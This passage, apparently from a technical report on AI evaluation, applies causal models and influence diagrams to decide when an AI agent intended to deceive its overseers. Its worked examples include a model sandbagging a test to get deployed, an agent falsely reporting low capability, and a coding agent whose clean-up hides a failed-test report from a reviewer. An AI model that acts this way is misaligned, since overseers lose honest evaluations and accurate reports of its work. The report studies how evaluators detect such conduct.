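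Halpern calls this a strong assumption, since it treats whatever values the added variables actually took as normal. He thinks it will often be reasonable in practice, because the things nobody mentions are usually as people expect. That is less reassuring in an incident investigation, where the unmentioned fact may be that the monitoring system was off that day.

The ranking also gives the modeller another choice. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that one could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. They reply that norms have sources other people can check, including how often things happen, moral rules, an institution's policies and how a device is supposed to work. The ranking is useful for omissions. In their example, a hospital has 100 doctors, none of them treats Billy, and only the doctor assigned to him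 counts as a cause of his still being ill. Similarly, a ranking could single out the one agent whose job was to report a fault from 99 others that also didn't report it.

The philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer argue that choosing variables carefully makes normality unnecessary. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that adding variables can always replace normality.

### Accuracy for the world, fidelity for the agent

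McDonald counts a model as accurate if it implies only true claims about its target, which in her survey is a situation. The target can instead be the agent's own representation of the situation. A model that is accurate about that representation has fidelity, even if it is badly wrong about the world.

In the table, the column for the environment's model restates the published tests. The other two columns contain inferences about what the same tests would require with a different target, which none of Hitchcock, Halpern or McDonald proposes.

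| Test | Environment's model | Agent's model | Evaluator's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No false counterfactuals | Implies only counterfactuals that are true of the situation | Implies the counterfactuals the agent acts on, true or false, and omits true ones it lacks | True about the situation and faithful about the agent |
| Distinct variables | No two variables describe the same event | Two variables wherever the agent takes one thing for two | Keeps both divisions and notes which variables correspond |
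| Serious possibilities | Those that matter to the question | Those the agent gives weight to, however odd | The evaluator's for the situation, the agent's for the agent |
| Enough variables | Enough to tell rival accounts of the cause apart | As many as the agent has, and no more | Enough for the situation, with none of the extra ones lent to the agent |
| Stability | Verdict on causation survives added variables | Verdict on intention is the same in every model that fits the agent equally well | Both |

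The test for false counterfactuals has to change for the agent's causal model. The sandbagging AI answered badly because it falsely believed that the examiner would then deploy it. Its causal model must include that false counterfactual, because without it the wrong answers have no purpose. The model must also leave out the true counterfactual, that she would refuse to deploy it even after a low score.

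Whether two variables are distinct can also depend on whose view is being modelled. In a model of what happened in Louis's accident, separate variables for the pedestrian's death and the uncle's would fail the test, because the pedestrian was his uncle and no intervention could make one die and the other live. A model of how Louis saw the accident needs both variables.

The test for serious possibilities shows that even the environment's model depends on judgment as well as on the world. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper that set out the 2005 definition, treats the choice of variables and of which contingencies to take seriously as subjective, depending partly on what the model is for. In an investigation, the evaluator makes those choices, so two careful evaluators could both have true equations and still disagree about what caused the examiner's decision. The evaluator has no such choice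 about the agent's model. There, Hitchcock's question about whether his readers had thought of the mauling becomes a factual question about the agent. If an agent suspects that every conversation is a test, and acts on that suspicion, the possibility belongs in its model even if the evaluator finds it absurd.

Of the tests for aptness, stability changes the most between the environment's model and the agent's. Adding a variable to the environment's model tests whether that model is apt, while adding one to the agent's model describes an agent with a different picture of its situation. The change of verdict in the trolley case is therefore not a sign of instability, since people who see the situation differently can have different intentions. An evaluator who can't tell which of several models an agent has should compute intention in each of them, and trust the verdict only if it is the same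 in all of them.

The intention test compares expected utilities and does not use normality. If an agent thinks something is unlikely, its probabilities already reflect that. So Halpern's normality ranking, and the arguments about who gets to choose it, matter for whether an agent's act caused the listener's decision, but not for what the agent meant by it.

### One act, two models

A coding agent runs a set of tests. One fails and leaves a failure report in a temporary folder. The disk is nearly full, so the agent runs a clean-up command that empties the folder. A reviewer uses a dashboard that lists any failure reports in that folder. The dashboard now shows none, so she thinks every test passed and approves the release. The agent believes she is reading the full test output, which is stored elsewhere.

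Let F be 1 if a test failed, C be 1 if the agent runs the clean-up, L be 1 if the dashboard lists a failure, and A be 1 if the reviewer approves. A model of the actual situation has these equations:

- L = 1 exactly when F = 1 and C = 0
- A = 1 exactly when L = 0

The agent's model has no L, and its only equation for the reviewer is that A = 1 exactly when F = 0. In both models, the clean-up frees disk space.

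The agent's model fails as a description of the environment because it implies that the reviewer will reject the release after a failed test, regardless of what happens to the folder, and she has just approved a release after a failed test. The model passes as a description of the agent, because the agent believes the review works that way. The environment's model describes the world accurately, but it fails as a description of the agent because it includes a route from the clean-up to the approval that the agent doesn't know about.

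It matters which model one uses for intention. Let approval be worth 10 to the agent and the disk space 1.

| Model | Clean up | Leave the folder | Leave it, approval guaranteed | Leave it, space guaranteed | Leave it, both guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment's | 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Agent's | 1 | 0 | not needed | 1 | not needed |

In the environment's model, leaving the folder alone is as good as cleaning up only if both the disk space and the approval are guaranteed. Both are therefore in the smallest set that passes the test, and the agent counts as having intended the approval. In the agent's model, guaranteeing the space is enough, so the agent intended only to free up the disk. The clean-up did cause the approval, and the reviewer holds a false belief that the agent doesn't share. But since the agent's model is the right one for intention, the agent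 misled the reviewer unwittingly.

If the evaluator uses a single model, it will misrepresent the agent's beliefs if the clean-up affects the approval in it, and the situation if the clean-up doesn't. The same problem arises whenever the agent acts on a false counterfactual. The evaluator's model therefore has to contain the agent's model as a separate part, with its own equations. The developer can then dispute one part without disputing the other, for example by saying that the agent had never read the dashboard's documentation. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers it an advantage of the formal approach that arguments about causes become arguments about which model better represents the world.

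### When the agent has no variable for the belief

The coding agent at least had a variable for whether a test failed, but other agents may have no variable for the proposition at issue or for what the listener believes.

In Halpern and Hitchcock's framework, a causal statement may mention only variables in the model, so a statement about a missing variable is neither true nor false there. A related gap appears in their example of Jones, who dies just before his 80th birthday. One variable records whether he died then or lived on, and another whether he was born. If the birth variable is set to "no", the other has no value, because both its values presuppose that he was born. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that one can't conclude from this model that Jones's birth caused his death. Halpern similarly remarks that if a model of a man with lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody can conclude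 from it that smoking was the cause. It would be a mistake to infer that smoking was harmless.

The clauses in the definition of deception are claims the evaluator makes about the agent, so they can be true or false even if the agent cannot express them.

The clause that S does not believe φ, for example, holds by default when S has no variable for φ. It is true in the same way that a thermostat doesn't believe the bridge is safe, so it is no evidence of insincerity. Such an agent can't know or believe that φ is false either, as the traditional definition requires. The two definitions can therefore disagree about a sandbagging model that represents only its score and the threshold for deployment. If the examiner is fooled, the definition from Sahbane and colleagues can count it as deceiving her about its mathematical ability, while the traditional definition can't. The traditional verdict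 seems better on this point. The agent has no idea of its own ability, so it couldn't have been sincere about it either. (An evaluator should still record that the examiner ended up with a false belief.)

If the agent's model has no variable for the listener's belief, this matters to the intention clause only under a stricter definition, which requires S to intend the false belief itself and not just T's decision. The test from Ward and colleagues requires a set of variables that contains the intended outcome. Without a variable for the belief, no such set exists, so by this test the agent did not intend the false belief and the stricter clause is false.

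That answer is safe only if the agent really lacks the variable. Evaluators usually have only a partial reconstruction of an agent's model, and a variable may be missing from the reconstruction because nobody looked for it. In that case the evaluator should record the clause as undetermined, since recording it as false would clear the agent because of a gap in the evaluator's work.

An agent may also represent the examiner's belief without calling it a belief. To test for this, we can follow Halpern and Hitchcock's lesson about rival causes and look for something that would differ between the two accounts. Suppose the examiner misreads a score of 40 per cent as 90. An agent that represents only the score and the threshold would expect her to deploy it, while an agent that represents her opinion would expect her not to. If the agent's choices depend on whether she is likely to misread the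 score, it has something that functions as a variable for her belief.

### Common errors and how to spot them

The easiest mistake is to attribute the evaluator's variables to the agent, because an investigator who knows how the dashboard works finds it hard to imagine not knowing. The investigator can check for this by deleting each variable in turn from the agent's part of the model and seeing whether the charge of intention still holds. If the charge depends on a variable such as L, the investigator needs evidence that the agent had that variable, not just that it could have worked it out.

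If the evaluator's causal model corrects the agent's mistakes, the symptom is the opposite. The agent's behaviour looks pointless, as the sandbagging model's wrong answers do. Some agents do act pointlessly, but an evaluator who finds no purpose in an elaborate act should first check whether she has credited the agent with knowledge it didn't have.

An evaluator can also include the agent's mistakes in the part of the model that describes the world, especially when the evaluator has only a transcript of the agent's reasoning. This shows when the evaluator concludes that the agent successfully deceived the listener, but the listener's records contradict that conclusion. In the case of the spy's lost signal, for example, the submarine's records would contradict it.

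Sometimes an accuser describes one act twice. Suppose the charge against the coding agent lists "cleared the temporary folder" and "deleted the failure report" as separate decisions. Emptying the folder includes deleting the report, and nobody can describe doing the first without the second, although the second sounds much more deliberate. If a combination of values makes no sense, two of the variables aren't distinct. The agent may never have looked in the folder, in which case "deleted the failure report" describes the act correctly but isn't in the agent's model.

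Variables can also have too few values. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of soldiers who obey a major over a sergeant when the two officers' orders conflict. If the model allows each officer only to order a march or say nothing, it can't represent a conflict, so it can't show whose order counts. Similarly, a model might allow an agent to answer truthfully or falsely but not to decline to answer. This removes a possible reference policy from the intention test and may change the verdict. A sign of this problem is that the agent's logs show it weighing an option the model leaves out.

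Finally, an evaluator may use a model that the agent acquired only after it acted. Halpern describes a child who at first thinks that throwing a rock breaks a bottle, and later learns that the rock has to hit it. Suppose that after the release someone tells the coding agent how the dashboard works, and a week later it runs the same command after another failed test. Its model now matches the environment's, and with the same payoffs it counts as intending the approval. The two commands are identical in the logs, so an evaluator has to check when the agent learned about the dashboard before treating the second as evidence about the first.

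## Working out the verdict when the models disagree

If an evaluator keeps the agent's model as a separate part of her own, she is describing a game of incomplete information, in which players may hold different beliefs about which game they are playing. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, distinguish incomplete from imperfect information, where a player knows how the game is set up but is unsure what has happened so far. The war game had imperfect information, because T didn't know whether S was strong but both players knew the payoffs and who could see what. The sandbagging model was wrong about what the examiner knew, and a single causal game that both players understand correctly cannot represent that mistake.

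Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, developed a framework for cases where the agents' models disagree. In their running example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI agent, whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The agent observes its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. It gets a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she doesn't.

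The human is testing the agent's honesty and can already see its capability. Her payoff is 1 for deploying an agent that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that didn't, and 0 for deploying nothing. The agent thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It believes the human sees only its report, and that her payoff is 1 for deploying a low-capability agent, −5 for deploying a high-capability one, and 0 for deploying nothing. So the agent is wrong about both what she can see and what she wants.

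### Putting both games into one structure

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the same kinds of variables as a causal game, but its arrows need only represent statistical dependence. A subjective MAID is a MAID together with the probability each player assigns to every subjective MAID under consideration, possibly including itself. An incomplete-information MAID consists of a set of players, a set of subjective MAIDs, and one member of that set designated as the objective model. The intention test sets variables to chosen values, so using it here requires reading the arrows causally, which turns the subjective MAIDs into subjective causal games.

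The example needs only two of them:

- M_E: the players are in the honesty test; the human is certain of M_E, and the agent is certain of M_A.
- M_A: the players are in the capability test; the human and the agent are both certain of M_A.

M_E is the objective model. M_A refers to itself, so the two lines also determine what the agent thinks the human thinks the agent thinks, and every further level of belief. The agent believes everybody agrees about the capability test, while the human knows exactly how the agent is mistaken.

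The beliefs have to meet a coherence condition. Write $P_i^{M}(M')$ for the probability that player i gives to M′ when the true model is M. Then

$$P_i^{M}\big(\{M' : P_i^{M'} = P_i^{M}\}\big) = 1$$

The condition means that each player is certain of its own beliefs, because it rules out every model in which it would believe something else. This is a natural assumption in game theory examples, but it is less safe for language models, whose beliefs seem to shift with context.

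Foxabbott and colleagues note in a footnote that the "ground truth" can also be read as the beliefs of an outside modeller. An evaluator can hardly read it any other way, since the objective model in her analysis is the one she wrote down. If that model were wrong, she could not tell from the mathematics.

### Why the beliefs have no common source

Game theorists usually handle incomplete information with a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information. Everyone's beliefs come from a common prior, which each player updates on what it privately knows. Over a set of subjective models, a common prior p has to satisfy

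$$p(M') = \sum_{M} P_i^{M}(M')\,p(M)$$

for every player i and every model M′. Try this for the agent and M_E. The agent gives M_E probability 0 whichever model is true, so the right side is 0 and p(M_E) must be 0. A common prior would therefore treat the actual situation as impossible, and the human, who is certain of M_E, could never have got her belief from it. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the assumption for this reason. They add, from a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, that belief systems with a common prior have measure zero among all possible ones.

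The problem in this example arises because the agent is certain that M_E is false. If it instead gave M_E some probability q above 0, whichever model was true, and the human always knew which test was being run, then setting p(M_E) = q and p(M_A) = 1 − q would satisfy the equation for both players. The situation would become one ordinary game in which chance picks the test and only the human learns which one. But an agent that never considered that the human might have another source of information gives that possibility no probability, and an evaluator who adds some for mathematical convenience is describing a different agent.

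### What the agent expects the human to do

To test intention, we need both the human's and the agent's policies in each model. In the honesty test, the human's best policy is to deploy when the report matches the capability she sees and refuse when it doesn't.

In the capability test she has only the report. If she expects honesty, deploying after a "low" report is worth 1 to her. If she expects the agent to report low whatever its capability, deploying after a "low" report is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is still better than refusing. She refuses after a "high" report. The agent therefore believes its best policy is to report low every time.

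When the agent's capability is high, it reports low capability, and the human does not deploy it despite seeing that the report is false. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that these policies are not a Nash equilibrium in either test. The agent would do better to tell the truth in the honesty test, and the human would do better to deploy the agent in the capability test.

They prove that incomplete-information MAIDs have Nash equilibria if there are finitely many models and options and the players forget nothing, but they consider these equilibria a poor guide to behaviour. The human is certain that she is in the honesty test, so equilibrium doesn't restrict what she would do in the capability test. In one equilibrium she would decide at random in the capability test, but the agent has no reason to expect that, because it thinks that test is real and that she is rational.

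The choice of equilibrium can decide whether the agent counts as deceptive. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the agent earns 0 whether it always reports low or tells the truth. The intention inequality then holds without guaranteeing anything, so the agent intends nothing. An accuser who picked that equilibrium would fail to show deception because of a human policy that the agent never expected.

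Foxabbott and colleagues propose recursive best response instead. It assumes that the players' beliefs about each other go only finitely deep. At the innermost level, the other player's policy is simply a fixed part of the surroundings, so the remaining player has an ordinary decision problem. One solves it, puts the resulting policy in place of that player's beliefs one level up, and repeats. In the evaluation game the steps are:

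1. The agent thinks that the human expects an honest report.
2. A human who expects honesty in the capability test deploys on "low" and refuses on "high".
3. Against that policy, the agent does best by always reporting low. The human, who understands the agent's mistake, predicts this.
4. She can see the capability, so she deploys only when the report is true.

The answer can depend on what the agent thinks the human expects of it. In the capability test, if an agent always reports "low", deploying on that report is worth 1 − 6p to the human, where p is the probability of high capability. At p = 0.1 this is positive, so she would deploy whether she expected honesty or knew that the agent always says "low". At p = 0.2 it is −0.2. An agent that thinks she expects honesty still expects to gain by lying, but one that thinks she knows it always says "low" expects her to refuse, so it has no reason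 to lie. The evaluator therefore has to find out both what the agent thought the human expected of it and what it thought she could see.

### Two other ways to represent a mistaken player

Before Foxabbott and colleagues, Gal and Pfeffer (2014) connected several influence diagrams in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*. Each diagram, called a block, represents a mental model. Within a block, an extra variable called a Mod node records which block a player believes governs a given decision. In their example, two baseball managers, Alice and Bob, hear public advice from experts. Each thinks the other will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise work out the best move. The top-level block represents reality, where both work out the best move.

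Gal and Pfeffer's equilibrium distinguishes a player's best response from the strategy it actually plays. The evaluation game could be written this way, with the honesty test as the top-level block and a Mod node recording that the agent decides by using the capability test. At the top level, the agent's best response would be to tell the truth, but it would actually play "always low", and that difference is its mistake. The same method covers an agent that departs from its own model, such as a language model that writes "low" out of habit. We learn less about why such an agent acted by comparing expected utilities. Gal and Pfeffer also tested the approach on rock-paper-scissors, where their program beat the top entries from a programming competition without knowing those entries' strategies in advance.

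Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming a common prior. This seems inconsistent with Gal and Pfeffer's account, in which players can hold conflicting and incorrect beliefs and each player has its own probabilities for its Mod nodes. Foxabbott and colleagues may be thinking of Gal and Pfeffer's result that the networks are equivalent to Bayesian games, which usually assume a common prior.

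Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, use "causal game" for something narrower than the report's usual sense. One fixed causal model turns the players' actions into outcomes, and none of the players knows which model it is. Each has a probability P(g) for every candidate model g, and for a single decision-maker they value an action a at

$$\sum_{c} u(c) \sum_{g} P_g(c \mid do(a))\,P(g)$$

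Here u(c) is the utility of outcome c, and do(a) means the player sets the action by intervention. Hammond and colleagues say this is essentially a Bayesian game with an unknown causal model, and that it is more restricted than their own framework. It would suit an agent that is unsure whether a low score leads to deployment. It fits the evaluation game badly, because the human knows the causal model and the agent is certain of a wrong one.

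### The verdicts in the evaluation game

Foxabbott and colleagues don't define intention or deception inside their framework, but the intention test carries over easily. One weights each side of the inequality by the agent's probabilities over models:

$$\sum_{M} P_A(M)\,\mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \sum_{M} P_A(M)\,\mathbb{E}^{M}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid \mathbf{W}}\Big]$$

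P_A(M) is the probability the agent assigns to M, and the other symbols are defined as before. Since this agent is certain of M_A, the sums reduce to the original test computed in the capability test.

We hold the human's policy in each model fixed while comparing the agent's policies. Sahbane and colleagues did the same in their experiments, reasoning that S rarely gains by deceiving, so T does best to keep believing S's signal even though it is sometimes false. Believing the signal is also the best policy here, since deploying on "low" is worth 0.4 to the human the agent imagines.

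The first case is the capability test, with truth-telling as the reference policy. Always reporting low gets the agent deployed every time and earns 1. Telling the truth gets it deployed only when its capability is low, which earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the inequality fails when nothing is guaranteed. If deployment is guaranteed whenever capability is high, truth-telling also earns 1 and the inequality holds. Guaranteeing deployment when capability is low would add nothing, because an honest agent is already deployed then. So the agent intends deployment exactly when its capability is high.

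In the honesty test, always reporting low succeeds only when the report is true and earns 0.8, while telling the truth earns 1. Since 0.8 ≤ 1, the inequality holds even when nothing is guaranteed. Minimality then leaves **Y** empty, so the agent intends nothing.

Suppose the agent's capability is high but it reports "low". Let φ be the proposition that its capability is low. The agent reports "low" whatever it observes, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about φ. The third clause of the definition therefore holds in either model. Whether the other clauses hold depends on whose model we use.

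If we use the agent's model for everything, the verdict is deception. In that model, the agent intends deployment. The human deploys, as she would if she had seen low capability, and she would have refused had she seen high capability, so she believes φ, which is false.

If we use the environment's model for everything, the agent intends nothing, and the human, who sees the high capability and refuses, has no false belief about it. The verdict is that the agent neither deceived the human nor tried to.

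The mixed rule takes the intention from the agent's model and the human's true belief from the environment's model, so the verdict is an attempted deception that failed.

An auditor who doesn't know that the human could see the capability makes the same error as the agent. She mistakes the agent's model, M_A, for the objective model and, like the auditor in the sandbagging case, records a successful deception. The deployment record would show that she was wrong.

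The second verdict follows from the inequality. In any model where the agent's policy earns less than the reference policy, the inequality holds even when no outcome is guaranteed. Using the environment's model throughout therefore misses failed attempts like this one.

To see which of the agent's two mistakes made the attempt fail, suppose the human can see the agent's capability but wants what the agent thinks she wants. She deploys low-capability agents and refuses high-capability ones, whatever they report. The lie fails again, and the agent gets 0.8 whether it lies or tells the truth.

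Suppose instead that she wants honesty but can't see the capability, and that she trusts reports and deploys whether the report is "high" or "low". The high-capability agent says "low" and she deploys it. She would have refused had she seen the capability next to the report, so she falsely believes that it is low. But an honest "high" would also have got the agent deployed, so the lie didn't change her decision. Read strictly, the first clause is about her decision, so the mixed rule would record only an attempt to deceive. That seems wrong, since she believes something false because the agent told her so in order to win deployment. This suggests that the clause should mention the listener's belief as well as her decision.

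### What happens with other reference policies

The calculations so far compared the agent's policy only with truth-telling. With two possible reports and two possible capabilities, the agent has two other policies. It could always report high, or always report the opposite of the truth. The table compares "always low" with each of these. "Always low" earns 1 in the agent's model and 0.8 in the environment's.

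| Reference policy | Earns in agent's model | Deployment intended, agent's model | Earns in environment's model | Deployment intended, environment's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.8 | When capability is high | 1 | Never |
| Always "high" | −1 | Always | −0.8 | When capability is low |
| Always the opposite | −0.8 | When capability is low | −1 | When capability is low |

Under the last row, the agent would not count as deceptive even in its own model. An agent that always reports the opposite also says "low" when its capability is high, so the two policies contain the same lie and comparing them can't reveal it. The only difference between them is the true "low" report, which is harmless.

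Ward and colleagues require only that some policy in the reference set satisfy the inequality, so adding a truth-telling policy to the set is enough for the agent to count as deceptive again. An evaluator should therefore check that the set contains at least one policy that is honest in the situation where she suspects a lie. Sahbane and colleagues did something like this when they trained agents not to deceive. Their first reference policy was one known to be safe, and they replaced it only when they found another safe policy that performed better.

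In the environment's model, the choice of reference policy affects what the agent counts as intending, but no choice leads to a verdict of deception. If the reference policy is "always high", the agent counts as intending deployment when its capability is low, but its report is then true. When its capability is high, the human refuses to deploy it, so the agent can't have intentionally caused deployment. Changing the reference policy therefore doesn't correct for using the wrong model.

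### An agent with doubts

Real agents may be less certain which test they are in. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to being in the honesty test and 1 − q to being in the capability test. Always reporting low is then worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.8 = 1 − 0.2q, and telling the truth is worth 0.8 + 0.2q. Lying is worth more when q is below one half. At q = 0.3, for example, lying is worth 0.94 and telling the truth is worth 0.86.

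Each context now specifies the test as well as the capability. If deployment is guaranteed when capability is high and the test is the capability test, truth-telling earns 1, which is more than 0.94, so the agent intends deployment in those contexts. But the actual context is the honesty test, where the lie doesn't lead to deployment. Under the literal definition, the agent didn't intentionally cause anything there, and its failed attempt seems to no longer count merely because the agent had a doubt.

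The remedy is to check what the agent intended in every context it couldn't rule out when it acted. It had seen its own capability but couldn't tell which test it was taking. In one of the two remaining contexts, it intended to get deployed by causing a false belief, and that should be enough for attempted deception. Likewise, the spy whose signals sometimes get lost is trying to mislead the submarines every time he sends one. Ward and colleagues want intention not to depend on success, and this reading meets that requirement when the agent is unsure of its situation.

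### The reversed case

The agent can also be wrong in the other direction. The capabilities, the probabilities and the agent's payoffs are unchanged, but the capability test is now real. The human sees only the report, and deploys the agent if the reported capability is "low" and refuses if it is "high". The agent, however, thinks that nobody reads the report and that someone else decides about deployment on other grounds. The report it has to file is prefilled with "low" in the capability field, and the agent leaves it that way although its capability is high. The human reads the report and deploys the agent.

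If the agent thinks its chance of deployment is r whatever it does, every policy it could follow earns r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 in its own model. "Always low" does no better than the truth, so the inequality holds without guaranteeing any outcome, and the agent intends nothing. Choosing a different reference policy doesn't change this, because an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. Even if the agent left the field alone for some other reason, such as saving effort, it didn't intend to be deployed.

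The environment's model has the same numbers as the agent's mistaken model in the original game. Leaving "low" in place earns 1, telling the truth earns 0.8, and the agent counts as intending deployment when its capability is high. The human falsely believes that the agent's capability is low, and the agent doesn't believe this. All three clauses hold, so if we use the environment's model throughout, we judge that the agent deceived. But that attributes to the agent a plan it couldn't have had, since it thought nobody would read the report.

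Under the mixed rule, the agent misled the human unwittingly. The report caused her false belief, but nothing in the agent's model connected the report with her decision. This case differs slightly from that of the coding agent that cleared the temporary folder, because clearing a folder isn't a message, while this agent entered a false statement in a field meant for a true one, on a form addressed to somebody.

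An evaluator who shares this agent's mistaken belief that nobody reads the form makes the opposite error from the auditor in the original game. She concludes that nobody was deceived and closes the case, while the human still believes that the system she deployed has low capability.

Doubt has a much larger effect here. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to the human relying on the report and otherwise thinks as before. Leaving "low" in place is now worth 0.2s more than telling the truth, so it is better for any s above 0. This difference disappears only if deployment is guaranteed in the contexts where the human reads the report and capability is high. An agent that sees even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the human will rely on the report therefore counts as intending deployment, and the verdict changes from unwitting misleading to full deception.

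Ward and colleagues accept results of this kind. They follow a list of requirements by Hal Ashton, who writes on definitions of intent for algorithms. Ashton holds that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely, because otherwise people could excuse any long-shot crime by its poor odds. This argument works well for an agent that takes a long shot because of the prize. It is weaker for an agent that left the field alone mainly to save effort, and for which the remote chance of a reader was worth 0.0002. Under the test, both agents intended deployment. An evaluator can at least report the size of the advantage along with the verdict, so that others can see how much of the agent's reason it could have been.

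### The four combinations

The two games and the cases where the agent is right about the report's effect give four combinations. In each, the agent has high capability, reports "low", and is certain of its own view. Truth-telling is the reference policy. Where the human doesn't depend on the report, she sees the agent's capability and is running the honesty test.

The three rules agree in the first and last rows, even though the agent in the last row is mistaken. The human does read the report, compares it with what she can see and refuses to deploy. Before reaching a verdict, an evaluator needs to resolve only those differences between the models that bear on one of the clauses.

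| What the agent thinks | What is true | Agent's model only | Environment's model only | Mixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human relies on the report | She relies on it | Deception | Deception | Full deception |
| The human relies on the report | She sees the capability herself | Deception | No deception | Attempted deception |
| Nobody reads the report | She relies on it | No deception | Deception | Unwitting misleading |
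| Nobody reads the report | She sees the capability herself | No deception | No deception | None |

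## Recovering the agent's own model from its behaviour

In the evaluation game, the example gave the agent's payoffs and its mistaken belief about the test. With a real system, the evaluator has to discover them. She may have no access to the system's weights, and its written reasoning may be unreliable, but she can usually put it in new situations and watch what it does.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

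Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into an experiment, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For instance, the experimenter could promise Bob the insurance money and see whether he still sets fire to his garage. If he doesn't, he intended to get the payout.

The formal version uses a policy oracle Γ, which is a map from interventions to policies. For every change that someone could make to the situation, it gives the policy that the agent would then follow. Write Γ(M) for the agent's policy π in the unchanged situation M. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

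$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma\big(M_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid \mathbf{W}}\big)$$

for some **Y** that contains the outcome's variable and some **W** that includes the context, with both as small as possible. The subscript has the same meaning as in the inequality for subjective intention. The definition mentions neither utilities nor beliefs. M is now a model of the actual environment, because that is where the evaluator makes her changes.

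### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to other researchers' results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, it still went to the end of the level, so by the test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by the test it had intended to get the coin.

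The first verdict shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. An agent that wanted both to get the coin and to finish the level would also have run to the end, and one would have to guarantee both outcomes to detect both motives. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every such combination is infeasible.

For GPT-4, they guaranteed outcomes by adding a sentence to the prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help. (The added sentence also makes it more likely that the heart attack is real, which could change the advice by itself.)

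In another exchange, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If he mentioned a banana first, it agreed, but if he mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered him towards "monkey" and moved on once he had said it. Under the test, GPT-4 therefore also intended him to say "monkey", as a means to "banana".

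The apple prompt is the best-designed part of these demonstrations because it serves as a control. Any added sentence might change a language model's response for reasons unrelated to the guarantee, but a similar sentence without a guarantee left GPT-4's aim unchanged. The C-4 translation, which GPT-4 refused once the user said he already knew how to make the explosive, had no such control. A third prompt could have had the user say that he had never made C-4, which names the explosive without guaranteeing anything. If GPT-4 had refused that too, the refusal would have been a reaction to the name, and the test would not have shown what GPT-4 wanted the user to learn.

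These were single exchanges with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Ward and colleagues counted its policy as changed whenever the meaning of its answer changed, although they note that responses can depend on the prompt in subtle ways. Anyone repeating the experiment should sample each prompt many times and include a control for every guarantee.

### When the experiment gives the right answer

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions:

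1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that after every possible intervention its policy maximises its expected utility.
2. It chooses π over an alternative π̂ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing outcomes at the values π would have produced does not change what π earns, so the intention inequality compares π and π̂ in the changed situation. If the agent did not intend the outcomes, π is still strictly better than every alternative in that situation, and an optimal agent would not switch. An agent that switches must therefore have intended them. Conversely, if the agent did intend the outcomes, some alternative is now at least as good as π, and by the second condition the agent no longer chooses π.

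The second condition is odd if it applies to every pair of policies. An agent facing a tie could then choose neither policy, since neither is strictly better. The condition makes more sense as a rule that the agent drops the original policy whenever another is as good.

Real agents may not follow that rule when two options tie, as they do in the evaluation game. In the capability test that the agent imagines, always reporting "low" earns 1, and telling the truth also earns 1 once deployment is guaranteed at high capability. An agent that lies out of habit when doing so loses it no reward would keep reporting "low", and the experiment would fail to detect its intention. The evaluator can break the tie with a small reward for true reports. At 0.05 per true report, lying still earns more without the guarantee (1.045 against 0.85), but truth-telling earns more with it (1.05 against 1.045).

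The first condition, that the agent does as well as possible after every intervention in the actual environment, is the bigger problem. Such an agent behaves as though it had the correct causal model. Ward and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as matching behavioural intention to subjective intention in the correct model. But the agent's model and the environment's then hardly differ, so the theorem is most reliable when using the wrong model does little harm. The agent in the evaluation game fails the condition even without an intervention, because it lies in the honesty test, where telling the truth would earn it more.

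The experiment can still work for mistaken agents. The coding agent that emptied a temporary folder, and so hid a failure report, didn't know that the reviewer relied on that report. If it is told that she will approve the release whatever happens, it still empties the folder, because the disk is still nearly full. If it is told that the disk will be cleared anyway, it has no reason to run the command. The experiment correctly shows that the agent intended to free disk space and not to get the approval, although it is wrong about how the review works. But because the theorem fails for mistaken agents, a correct result isn't guaranteed.

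### How the agent learns about the guarantee

A guarantee of the outcome, like the university lottery described by Hammond and colleagues, can change an agent's policy only if the agent is told about it or finds out. If the testers secretly arrange to deploy the agent whatever it reports, it will go on reporting "low" because, as far as it knows, nothing has changed.

Theorists often assume this difficulty away. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the agent's policy an exact description of the change as an input. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show how much an agent must know to adapt, because any knowledge needed to adapt to a known change is also needed to adapt to an unknown one. But an evaluator can't assume that the agent understood or believed what she told it about the change.

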